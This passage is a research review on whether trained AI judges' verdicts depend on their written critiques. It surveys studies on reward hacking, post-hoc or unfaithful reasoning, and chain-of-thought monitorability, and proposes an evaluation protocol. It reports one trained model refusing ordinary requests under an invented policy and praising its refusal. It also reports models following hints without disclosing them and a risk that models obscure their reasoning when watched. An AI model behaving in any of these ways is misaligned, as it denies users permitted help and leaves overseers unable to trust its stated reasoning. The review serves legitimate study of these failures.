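When the judge was trained on the verdict reward alone, its verdict accuracy rose by about two points, but it chose less relevant criteria and made more mistakes on them. Rubric guidance, which lets the model reassess its own output with a reference rubric in view during training, improved the choice of criteria, but local accuracy still ended below its starting point. A judge can therefore get better at choosing criteria while getting worse at judging them, and a single overall content score could hide this. Because the matched criteria change as the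 rubrics change, local accuracy is not measured on exactly the same decisions each time.

The criterion reward uses a probe, which here is a separate 4-billion-parameter model trained to identify which response does better on one criterion. Its input excludes the other criteria, the judge's marks and the final verdict. Chen and colleagues froze the probe's weights before reinforcement learning, so it applies the same standard at every step.

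Chen and colleagues plotted the judge's agreement with this probe during a run without the criterion reward. Agreement fell sharply while the verdict reward rose steadily. The run seems to have kept the rubric guidance, so it wasn't strictly verdict-only. The probe may also have become less reliable during the run, since it was trained on the larger model's criteria and the judge's criteria could drift away from those. But probe error can't explain the whole decline, because local accuracy, which uses references based on human feedback, also fell.

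Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge adjusts its marks to fit the verdict. For example, it might mark "answers in a full sentence" as favouring A in the sorting comparison, although only B is a sentence. But if every mark favours A and the judge adds them up to reach its verdict, the verdict still depends on the adjusted marks. The checklist test that Somov and colleagues used for grading would suit these rubrics well. An experimenter could change the marks to favour B, keep both responses visible to the judge, and check whether the verdict changes to B.

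### Right verdicts with unsound critiques

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of a judge's correct verdicts in which the critique misses why the chosen response is better, and calls this spurious correctness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference critique for each comparison. On HelpSteer3 it summarized the human annotators' comments, but on the other two benchmarks it had only the correct label. It then picked out the decisive reasons in the reference and failed any judge's critique that did not identify them. On a sample of 53 critiques, its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators.

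Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 judges on verdicts alone, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that came with an unsound critique.

| Benchmark | 8B judge, before | 8B judge, after | 14B judge, before | 14B judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 20.1 | 29.0 |
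| PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 36.9 | 45.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter judge got worse by seven to nine points on every benchmark. The smaller judge hardly changed. Its 1.2-point improvement on HelpSteer3 is within sampling error, since the test set has about 2,000 comparisons and each figure is based on roughly 1,500 correct verdicts. Before training, the larger judge's critiques were sounder than the smaller judge's on all three benchmarks. Afterwards, the two were about level.

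Spurious correctness is measured only among correct verdicts, so it can rise even when a judge improves overall. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.2%. Spurious correctness increased slightly, but the share of all comparisons with both a correct verdict and a sound critique also rose, from 62.4% to 66.1%. For the larger judge, that share fell on all three benchmarks, including from 44.5% to 40.1% on HelpSteer3.

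Together with the results on rubrics and rationale consistency, this suggests that verdict-only training often, but not always, leads to a decline in the content of critiques. The evidence comes from three separate research groups, but it is less varied than that implies, because all three trained Qwen3 judges, used HelpSteer3 for both training and testing, and relied on language models to score the critiques.

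### Equal accuracy, different results

Lai and colleagues also used two existing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, to train other models. The judges had nearly the same accuracy, with 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3 and a gap of at most 0.6 points on the other two benchmarks. But on HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an unsound critique, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. On PPE-Preference, the figures were 62.4% and 36.9%.

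Each judge then supplied the reward for training a copy of Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The reward rose in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the trained model's average score on outside tests kept improving, but with RRM-32B it collapsed. The model had evidently learned to earn higher rewards from RRM-32B without giving better answers.

Lai and colleagues blame the unsound critiques. However, the model being trained receives only the verdict, so a bad critique can harm it only through a bad verdict. RRM-32B's verdicts must have been wrong on the kinds of responses that appeared during training, even though they were as accurate as Qwen3-14B's on the benchmarks. The verdicts could have been wrong because they were based on bad critiques. They could equally have been wrong without depending on the critiques, if verdicts and critiques reflected the same shallow preferences. The judges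 also differ in size and training history.

A cleaner comparison is between each Qwen3 judge and its verdict-only version. The 14-billion-parameter judge's critiques were clearly worse in the verdict-only version, yet models trained with that version averaged 59.4 on eight tests, compared with 59.1 for models trained with the original judge. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the average fell from 58.1 to 57.6, although its critiques had hardly changed. Neither comparison suggests that worse critiques do much harm by themselves.

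Rewarding a judge for sound critiques as well as right verdicts raised those averages to 61.7 and 59.7. Across all the judges tested, the share of comparisons with both a right verdict and a sound critique correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained models' performance, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. These correlations are based on only a handful of judges, some of which had been trained to do well on the quality being measured. Lai and colleagues make a good case that sound critiques predict a useful judge, but that can be true whether or not the verdicts depend on the critiques.

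Other work confirms that judges with similar accuracy can have very different effects. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to score single responses from 0 to 9, treating GPT-OSS-120B's scores as correct. Some judges learned to imitate that model's written reasoning before reinforcement learning on the scores, while others had only the reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter judges of both kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well, at 85.94 and 85.10 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

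Models trained with the judges that had never imitated the reasoning received high rewards from those judges but not from GPT-OSS-120B. Models trained with the imitating judges scored well with both, but Liu and colleagues found that one of these models was refusing ordinary requests, inventing a policy that forbade them, and then praising its own refusal. The researchers did not test the judges' written reasoning, so the contrast provides little evidence about whether the scores depended on it.

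### Why content scores cannot measure dependence

Rationale consistency, local accuracy and spurious correctness all compare a critique with a reference. None of the three studies changed a critique to see whether the verdict would change too. During training, critiques can come to match a reference more closely while verdicts depend on them less, or the reverse.

Suppose annotators gave three reasons in the sorting comparison: B puts 9.11 above 9.9, B states the wrong order as a fact, and A does not explain its order. The invented figures below describe one judge before training and after two possible training runs.

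| | Before training | After run X | After run Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | "9.9 is larger than 9.11, so B is wrong, and it states its order as fact. A is better." | "A is clear and accurate. A is better." | "9.9 is larger than 9.11, so B is wrong, and it states its order as fact. A could have explained its order, but A is better." |
| Human reasons recovered | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| P(A) after the judge's own critique | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
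| P(A) after a critique arguing for B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.95 |

In run X, the content of the critique collapses, but the verdict depends on it as much as before. In run Y, the critique improves, but the verdict stops depending on it. A monitoring system based on rationale consistency would flag X but not Y. Someone who audits the judge by reading its critiques would learn little from X's and know it, but Y's would give them false confidence.

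DeCert, a method from Sun and colleagues, scores a critique's text separately on whether its claims are valid, whether they cover the important issues, and whether they support the verdict. In one example, two responses calculate how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gives the right answer, 6.62 hours, while B makes a conversion error and arrives at about five minutes. One critique calls B's figure "factually correct" but still prefers A, mainly for its presentation. It scores 0.23 for validity and 0.50 for coverage, but a full 1.00 for support because its stated reasons favour A.

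The support score comes closest to measuring dependence, but a critique written to fit a verdict the judge had already chosen would also get a full score. It is most useful for catching open contradictions between the critique and the verdict. When Sun and colleagues reversed the verdict and kept the critique unchanged, the support score dropped noticeably in 95.5% of cases, the coverage score in 7.0% and the validity score in 1.0%. Measuring only the quality of the reasons can therefore miss almost every case in which the verdict contradicts them.

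Sun and colleagues also ran an intervention in which they edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the critique changed with it. Their training raised the rate of such changes from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen judge. This establishes that the critique depends on the responses. Whether the verdict depends on the critique remains untested, and Sun and colleagues say that they have not shown the critiques to reflect the judge's actual decision process. Their training used fixed sets of preferred and rejected critiques instead of reinforcement learning on fresh outputs.

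Definitions of faithfulness add to the confusion. To exclude hidden influences, Tapwal and colleagues call an explanation faithful if, once the evidence is fixed, knowing the explanation doesn't change the distribution of verdicts. But a judge that sometimes argues for A and sometimes for B on the same comparison, and follows its argument each time, fails this definition because its verdicts depend on its critiques.

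### What a decline in content implies about dependence

The reward itself provides one link between content and dependence. Under verdict-only reward, the average reward that follows a given critique is

expected reward = P(correct verdict | comparison, critique)

If the verdict does not depend on the critique, the probability that it is correct is the same for every critique of that comparison. A careful critique and a vague one then receive the same reward on average, so reinforcement learning does not favor either. The critiques would then change only by chance or as a side effect of other updates.

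This makes the increase in one-sided praise, from 18% to 62% of reasons, harder to interpret. If the verdicts were independent of the critiques from the start, praise would have earned no more reward than careful comparison, and its growth could only be a side effect. If the verdicts did depend on the critiques, short praise for the right response may have been a reliable way to produce the right letter, and training would have favoured it directly. The second explanation is at least as plausible, and it would mean that the critiques got worse because the verdicts depended on them.

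Early answering could help separate these explanations, since a judge that used its praise to reach the verdict would be less certain of the verdict before it wrote the praise.

### A judge rewarded only for its reasons

A side experiment in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives the most direct sign that training can lead a judge to give verdicts that don't follow from its critiques. The experiment rewarded the judge only for matching the human reasons, not for its verdict, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. In the sorting comparison, this would mean writing that B has the wrong order and then choosing B.

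A contradiction like this is visible in the judge's ordinary output, so finding it doesn't require editing the critique. It can be explained by the reward, which was the same whichever letter followed the critique. The updates therefore did not, on average, push the verdict towards the critique or away from it. Any agreement between them was left over from earlier training, and changes to the shared weights could erode it. The researchers describe the result as reward hacking, although contradicting the critique did not increase the judge's reward.

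A short note mentions the experiment but doesn't report how often the contradictions occurred, when they began or how large the judge was. The experiment also reverses the usual situation. Verdict-only reward does penalize a judge that writes a sound critique and then picks the wrong response, so open contradictions should be less common under that reward. The more likely failure is a critique that agrees with the verdict but has no influence on it, which no one can detect just by reading the two.

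A judge's verdicts can depend on its critiques even if the two often contradict each other. For example, a judge that always chose the response its critique argued against would depend on the critique completely. Contradictions show that the verdict does not follow from the stated reasons. To find out whether those reasons affect the verdict, an experimenter has to change them.

### The missing series

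No published study appears to have run early-answering, injected-error or paraphrase tests on successive checkpoints of a judge. The label experiments by Tapwal and colleagues do not alter the critiques, and they test judges only after training. Han and colleagues compared stages of training, but they studied general reasoning models rather than judges.

The claim that verdict-only training makes judges' critiques post hoc rests on inference from what the critiques say. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and Chen and colleagues both make that inference, but neither tests it by changing a critique to see whether the verdict changes. Researchers have run causal tests repeatedly during training, including Yu and colleagues' CIR measurements, on models that solve problems instead of comparing responses.

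## Causal tests repeated during the training of other reasoning models

Several research groups have repeated causal tests during the training of models that solve puzzles and mathematics problems. Like judges, most of these models were rewarded for their final answer regardless of their reasoning. Yu and colleagues came closest to a series of tests on a judge. They measured CIR, the score based on truncated reasoning, on 40 tasks before and after training.

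### Forty tasks with a reward for the right answer

Yu and colleagues used four small instruction-following models that had not been trained to reason before answering: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles, such as rotating a matrix, filling in a small sudoku or counting the 1s in a binary number, and check the answers. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples and rewarded only the answer. They call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and training a judge on labelled verdicts works the same way.

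For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues conclude that on tasks with a final CIR near zero, the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

In some cases the written reasoning could contribute little to the answer. On matrix puzzles, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a list of operations that the model never carried out in writing. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, the Llama model's reasoning by the end of training was only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its format instructions, so it contained no information about the puzzle.

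CIR did not fall on the other 21 tasks, so the reward did not reliably preserve or remove the dependence. Starting CIR explains some of the difference between tasks. Its rank correlation with final CIR was 0.40, so reasoning tended to matter at the end of training on the tasks where it had mattered at the beginning. Model size may matter too, since the smallest Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks.

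### Whether a second reader can recover the answer

CIR measures whether the model uses its reasoning. Yu and colleagues paired it with sufficiency of reasoning (SR), which measures whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to follow to the same answer. It takes four steps:

1. The experimenter deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word in the reasoning.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question and the reasoning and reports the answer that the reasoning leads to.
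3. The second model does the same without seeing the question.
4. The reasoning scores 1 if the two reported answers match and 0 if they differ.

If the reasoning is vague, the second model needs the question to fill the gaps, and its two answers tend to differ. SR fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Changes in SR had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in accuracy. The correlation for CIR was only 0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

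To use SR on a judge, an experimenter would hide the two responses instead of the question. A high score would then be easy to get. A generic critique such as "Response A is clearer and more accurate" would get a perfect score, because it leads any reader to A whether or not the responses are visible. Two random guesses between A and B would also match half the time. SR is more informative on tasks with many possible answers, where a reader can seldom recover the right one from vague text.

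### Training the same model without reasoning

To find out why CIR was so low on some tasks, Yu and colleagues trained more copies of the 3-billion-parameter model to answer immediately, keeping everything else the same. On tasks where the reasoning model had finished training with both CIR and SR below 0.15, the copy that answered immediately was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the remaining tasks, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate.

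This comparison avoids the main weakness of early answering, because neither model has to answer from an interrupted text of a kind absent from its training. It shows that a model can learn to do the low-scoring tasks directly. The reasoning model could have solved them differently, but a direct solution is the simplest explanation for its low CIR.

The same idea explains where CIR rose. Yu and colleagues report that CIR and SR increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. To succeed on these tasks, the model presumably had to work something out in writing, so training reinforced both the written steps and the habit of following them.

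A separate run on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, fits this explanation. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point gain in accuracy is below the 50-point threshold, so that threshold describes only one set of puzzles and one model and should not serve as a general rule.

High scores still do not mean that the reasoning is correct. One problem from this run asks for the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3, which is a square of area 4.5. After training, the model describes the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. Either two mistakes happened to cancel, or the model already had the answer and wrote a calculation that led to it. Truncation alone might not distinguish these cases, since the number appears only at the end in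 both.

### Restoring the dependence

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write clear, step-by-step reasoning for eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate a number of these examples, without supervising the final answers. The table gives approximate scores at the end of reinforcement learning.

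| Examples imitated first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without the examples, CIR dropped quickly from about 0.1 and stayed low, but with them it rose during the same reinforcement learning. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Rewarding answers can therefore strengthen the dependence if the model starts out writing helpful reasoning.

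The second remedy adds the score to the reward:

reward = correctness of the answer + β × CIR

To save computation, the researchers measured CIR at ten cut points instead of after every token. With β = 1, CIR rose during training while accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. SR also rose, and because the reward did not include it, this is better evidence of a real improvement than the rise in CIR. Training rewarded CIR directly, so its rise may only mean that the model learned to score well on it.

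A model can easily get a high CIR by leaving the answer until the last sentence of its reasoning and then copying it. An output from a model trained with the CIR reward suggests that this can happen. When asked how many 1s the number 102202527 has in binary, the model writes out a binary number containing eight 1s, then gives the total as 16. The correct count is 17. The model's final answer could still depend entirely on the sentence giving that total. A judge trained this way might write a page of remarks, name a winner that they do not support, and still get a high CIR. Injecting errors into the remarks would expose this.

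Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a similar reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. It needs no labels and no second model to read the reasoning. They report that it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. A judge could satisfy such a reward with a critique that only names the winner, because that critique is fully informative about the verdict.

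### A shortcut in the prompt

A model solving arithmetic problems can reach its answer through its written reasoning or directly from the problem, just as a judge can reach its verdict through its critique or directly from the comparison. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measured how the balance between these two routes shifted over a training run. They added a remark to each problem saying that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer, which was right 75% of the time. They rewarded the model, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, for every correct answer.

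At successive training steps, the researchers changed the guessed number in one of two places: in the prompt, or in the model's written reasoning. They flipped its sign, doubled it or replaced it at random, and recorded how far the distribution of answers moved each time. Writing K for the size of the movement, the score is

balance = (K_reasoning − K_prompt) / (K_reasoning + K_prompt)

A value of 1 means that only the number in the reasoning matters, and −1 means that only the number in the prompt does. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the balance became more negative during training. The model also increasingly followed wrong guesses, while seldom mentioning the professor's number. Under most of the training methods tested, accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score a model gets by always copying the guess, so accuracy did not distinguish these methods.

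Training could reward similar shortcuts in judges. If the longer response is the better one in three quarters of the training comparisons, a judge can get much of its reward just by choosing the longer response. A researcher could run the same test by planting a cue like this, as Tapwal and colleagues planted labels, and changing it in the prompt and in the critique at each checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues also found ways to shift the balance back without changing the reward. They changed the step in which the algorithm updates the weights:

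- The update mask stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the algorithm computes the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that computation alone but blocks the learning signal along the same connections.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the written reasoning contribute directly to the change in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that the model learns not to lean on it too heavily.

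The balance stayed near or above zero with either mask or with CoT Gradient. FACT helped less consistently. CoT Gradient also gave much higher accuracy on problems with a wrong guess.

The benefit of CoT Gradient was narrower when the training tasks contained no planted hints. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics and inserted wrong hints only during testing. Models trained with the ordinary method and with CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often. The ordinary model mentioned the hints less and less during training, while the CoT Gradient model kept mentioning them. CoT Gradient thus made the reasoning more complete about what influenced the answers, but the hints still changed the answers.

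These experiments also gave reasons for caution about measuring how much a model depends on its reasoning. One score that Jia and colleagues tried uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, to compare the model's answer distribution with and without access to the reasoning. They applied it to two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but it nevertheless scored as less dependent on its reasoning. The score may not have been wrong, because acknowledging a hint is different from depending on the written reasoning. But a related score, computed with access to the prompt blocked, also behaved erratically when the model was almost certain of its answer.

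Trained judges are often almost certain of their verdicts. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's internal representation, then compare the total for the reasoning with the total for the prompt. This method has its own drawback across a series of checkpoints. Since the totals sum over all tokens, the reasoning's share may grow simply because the reasoning gets longer.

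### Models that reason in vectors

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested every saved checkpoint of models that learn to reason in numerical vectors instead of words. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on ProsQA. Each ProsQA question describes a network of links and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. The training method, COCONUT, starts with written reasoning steps and replaces one more of them with a vector every five epochs (passes through the data).

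The researchers changed a link in each of 405 test questions so that the other candidate became correct, and checked the result with a search program. They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly switched to the new answer. The equivalent test in the sorting comparison would be to swap the contents of the two lists and see whether the verdict moves from A to B.

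Between epochs 11 and 20, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the rate of correct switches fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. At a late checkpoint, the model answered 97% of questions correctly after edits that left the answer unchanged, but only 21% after edits that reversed it, so edits in general had not confused it. Replacing the vectors with random noise also changed fewer answers as training went on. The rate of correct switches fell in the same way in two more GPT-2 runs and in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

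Jin and colleagues used the saved checkpoints to find the cause of the fall in the switch rate. When they replaced the third step six epochs later, the fall also came six epochs later, so it depended on when the written step was removed, not on the amount of training. Training the vectors to predict the steps they replaced raised the final switch rate from 10% to 30%. A second method, CODI, also ended with a very low rate, but its model had hardly ever switched correctly even earlier in training, a difference that testing only the final checkpoints would have missed.

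Jin and colleagues trained their models by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and a judge always keeps its written critique. A comparison model that kept its written steps had a switch rate of 72.5%. The study is therefore weak evidence about what will happen to a judge, although one other result is relevant to two-way verdicts.

The researchers trained two models on the same grade-school mathematics problems. One chose between the correct answer and a wrong one, and the other had to produce the number. As training went on, replacing the vectors with noise changed fewer of the two-option model's answers and more of the open-ended model's. The models differed in more than answer format, since each had its own preliminary training and only one saw the wrong options. Still, the result would be expected if choosing between two options leaves more room for shortcuts.

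### What longer and shorter texts do to a truncation curve

Reinforcement learning often changes the length of the reasoning, which alone can change a truncation score. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO on correctness and format. The researchers located the first sentence in each output at which a program could extract the correct answer. During training, words associated with checking became more common both before that sentence, where they may be useful, and after it.

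Wei and colleagues attribute the growth in text after the answer to how GRPO assigns credit. Early in training, successful outputs already repeated their answer slightly more often than failed ones on the same problem. GRPO assigns the same credit to every part of an output, so it reinforced the repetitions along with the steps that led to the answer. Something similar may have happened to the 8-billion-parameter judge of Whitehouse and colleagues, whose critiques came to include re-evaluations of the responses.

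Suppose a judge's confidence in its verdict is 0.5 through the first five sentences of its critique, rises to 0.98 at the sixth, which states the deciding fact, and stays there until the critique ends after ten sentences. With one cut after each sentence, five of the ten cuts fall in the undecided part, and CIR is about 0.13. Later in training, the judge writes the same ten sentences and adds six more that check its conclusion. Now only five of the sixteen cuts fall in the undecided part, and CIR drops by more than a third, to 0.08, even though the verdict depends on the sixth sentence exactly as before.

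Longer reasoning sometimes goes with a higher CIR. Across Yu and colleagues' tasks, the two had a correlation of 0.7 for the smallest Qwen model. The effect of length depends on where the text is added. Extra work before the answer delays the point at which the model becomes sure, whereas extra checking afterwards adds cuts at which nothing changes.

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, found that reasoning first grew and then shrank during training. They trained several models on mathematics, commonsense questions and multiple-choice questions about code, rewarded only correct answers, and tested the models every 50 steps. Accuracy rose throughout, while the share of outputs with correct reasoning fell. By the end, the models performed about as well with their reasoning switched off as with it on, which suggests they had learned to do the tasks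 directly.

The fall in correct reasoning is less striking than it sounds because Singh and colleagues counted reasoning as correct only if it contained no false statements and skipped no steps. A model that wrote less would therefore fail more often even if everything it wrote was true. Their main plots also pool different models and tasks, so it is hard to tell how general the pattern is. The test without reasoning is the stronger result because it amounts to a truncation test at zero length. Singh and colleagues also found that accuracy on tasks outside the training set dropped as the reasoning shrank, so the direct solutions seem to have been specific to the trained task.

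### Evidence of more faithful reasoning

Reasoning can also become more open as it gets shorter. In an informal report on a research forum, two researchers describe training Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with a penalty for long correct answers. They then tested the models on general-knowledge questions that contained a hint. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, the share whose reasoning openly relied on the hint grew with the penalty's strength and the number of training steps. Shorter texts were more open to begin with, but the researchers estimate that about 59% of the increase remained after they adjusted for length.

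The measured effect of length penalties on faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is defined. Earlier work found that the penalties reduced it, but counted any mention of the hint as faithful. The two researchers got similar results on the older models when they used that count, but found an increase in faithfulness when they required the reasoning to rely on the hint. Both counts measure only disclosure, so a judge trained with a length penalty could disclose more in its critiques without its verdicts depending on them any more than before. Bakker and Anwar treat compressed reasoning as one way a model becomes harder to monitor.

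*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is also more optimistic, and describes reinforcement learning on checkable answers as spontaneously aligning a model's reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes a loss of monitorability to flaws in the reward itself. Both can be right if the outcome depends on which behaviour earns the reward. A reward that a model can earn by following a professor's guess is flawed in this way, as is a preference label that happens to correlate with length.

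OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) covers reinforcement learning alongside earlier stages of training. Monitorability here means how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. The study's two proxies for monitorability are how well a model performs without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains, which is called controllability. A highly controllable model could reshape or obscure its reasoning when it is being watched, a risk OpenAI had examined in separate work.

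According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability, which is a model's control over the text of its reasoning. Performance without reasoning improves with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training. The finding about reinforcement learning therefore concerns controllability, and a model can control what it writes while its answers still depend on it. OpenAI calls controllability and performance without reasoning imperfect measures, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

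### How closely judge training resembles these cases

The finding about initial training matters for judges because developers tend to build them from strong models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more without written reasoning. In many comparisons, a judge built on such a model may be able to identify the better response without a critique, even before reinforcement learning begins. The reward would then do little to make its verdicts depend on the critique.

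Accuracy gains in judges are also modest. Whitehouse and colleagues' smaller judge gained 16 points on RewardBench, and Chen and colleagues' judge gained only two on HelpSteer3. In Yu and colleagues' puzzles, CIR and SR tended to fall when accuracy gains were below 50 points. A judge that starts at chance, 50%, can gain at most 50 points, so the comparison needs a different scale. Whitehouse and colleagues' judge eliminated 53% of its errors, about the same share as the model trained on hard MATH problems, whose CIR more than doubled. No experiment has established which scale predicts the change in dependence.

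The two-way format is harder to match. Yu and colleagues favored tasks with more than two possible answers, so their 40 tasks offer little guidance on binary choices. Results from Jin and colleagues' two-option models suggest that binary choices make a decline more likely, but those models were tiny and reasoned in vectors.

Other features of judge training could keep verdicts dependent on critiques. Yu and colleagues trained on thousands of puzzles from a single generator, so a model could learn one direct method for all of them. Preference data covers essays, code, advice and mathematics, and no single method works across all of these except crude cues such as length. Many judges also begin by imitating a stronger model's evaluations. This could help, because a few dozen worked examples were enough to reverse the fall in CIR on eight puzzles. However, the rubrics of Chen and colleagues'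 judge got worse despite such imitation.

The balance probably differs between comparisons within one training run. Choosing between a helpful answer and an obvious distortion of it resembles the puzzles that a model learned to solve directly. Choosing between two long solutions to a mathematics problem, only one of them correct, is closer to the hard MATH problems, where written work was useful and CIR rose. Whitehouse and colleagues' training data mixed both types of comparison, so average dependence could stay flat while dependence fell on the distorted answers and rose on the mathematics.

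## Comparing checkpoints: how to design the series and what its curves can show

During training, a judge's verdicts can come to depend less on its critiques for some comparisons and more for others, so a series of checkpoints needs enough comparisons of each kind to show both changes. It also needs controls for everything else that changes during training, such as the judge's accuracy, its confidence and the length of its critiques. The protocol below is a proposal, and parts of it come from experiments on other models and from the statistics of model evaluation.

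### A protocol

1. Before training, the experimenter sets aside 500 labelled comparisons that the judge will never train on. They should be of several kinds, such as obvious distortions, mathematics problems and close calls between two good essays.
2. The experimenter saves the judge before reinforcement learning and at about nine later steps, with the early ones closer together.
3. At every checkpoint, the judge writes four critiques of each comparison in each order, with the same sampling settings throughout.
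4. One language model, with fixed weights and fixed instructions, writes all the injected errors and paraphrases for the whole series.
5. The experimenter runs the truncation, injected-error, paraphrase and transplant tests, and records the log-odds of the verdict each time. Accuracy and critique length go into the same record.
6. The experimenter repeats the whole training run at least three times with different random seeds.

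This comes to 4,000 critiques per checkpoint, or about 2 million tokens if the critiques are as long as those from Whitehouse and colleagues' judge. The experimenter should also decide in advance which score and which difference between checkpoints is the main result, because four tests on ten checkpoints offer many chances to find a striking curve.

The editing model has to stay the same at every checkpoint because a better editor would write more convincing errors, and the judge would then seem to depend more on its critiques. A commercial model can change while keeping its name, so an open model is safer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes a similar argument about using one AI scorer to rate a model before and after fine-tuning. The scorer's biases cancel in the comparison if they are the same both times. An editor's biases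 cancel less completely because it may be harder to insert errors into late critiques than into early ones. The experimenter should therefore check a sample of edits from the first and last checkpoints by hand, without knowing which checkpoint each came from.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to reduce noise. At that setting, the judge always writes its most probable critique. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with probabilities of being right spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero turns each probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

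### How large a change has to be

If a test changes a share p of the verdicts on n comparisons, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 comparisons and a share near one half, this is 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such shares, measured independently, has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a fall of less than about 6 points could easily be chance.

Two checkpoints tested on the same comparisons are not independent, and pairing the results by comparison usually reduces the error. Miller gives the formula, in which r is the correlation between the two sets of results:

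SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

If results at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference falls from 3.2 points to 2.2. Suppose a transplant changes 50% of verdicts at the first checkpoint and 42% at the last. If we treat these shares as independent, the 8-point drop is about 2.5 standard errors. If the transplant changed the verdict only at the first checkpoint in 14% of the comparisons and only at the last in 6%, the paired standard error is 2.0 points, and the same drop is four standard errors.

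Readings of the same comparison are not independent, so counting each one separately can make the standard error too small. If the judge gave the same result in both orders every time, counting 1,000 readings instead of 500 comparisons would shrink the reported error from 2.2 points to 1.6 without adding any information. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The simplest remedy is to average the readings for each comparison and calculate the error from the 500 averages.

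Sampling more critiques still reduces the variance, but only to a limit. In an example where Miller assumes that difficulty varies evenly across questions, averaging four answers per question halves the variance. Even unlimited answers could remove only two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a plotted training curve does not show this remaining error. Every checkpoint faces the same questions, so the fluctuations in the curve reflect only the randomness of the answers, and even a smooth curve might look different on another 500 questions. In one of Wang's examples, two models started from the same checkpoint and trained separately, and one stayed ahead on 500 programming tasks throughout training. A paired analysis of one answer per task put the gap at only 1.7 standard errors, but averaging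 each task over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The same averaging would reduce the noise in a judge's curve, though it would also make it harder to see at which step a change began.

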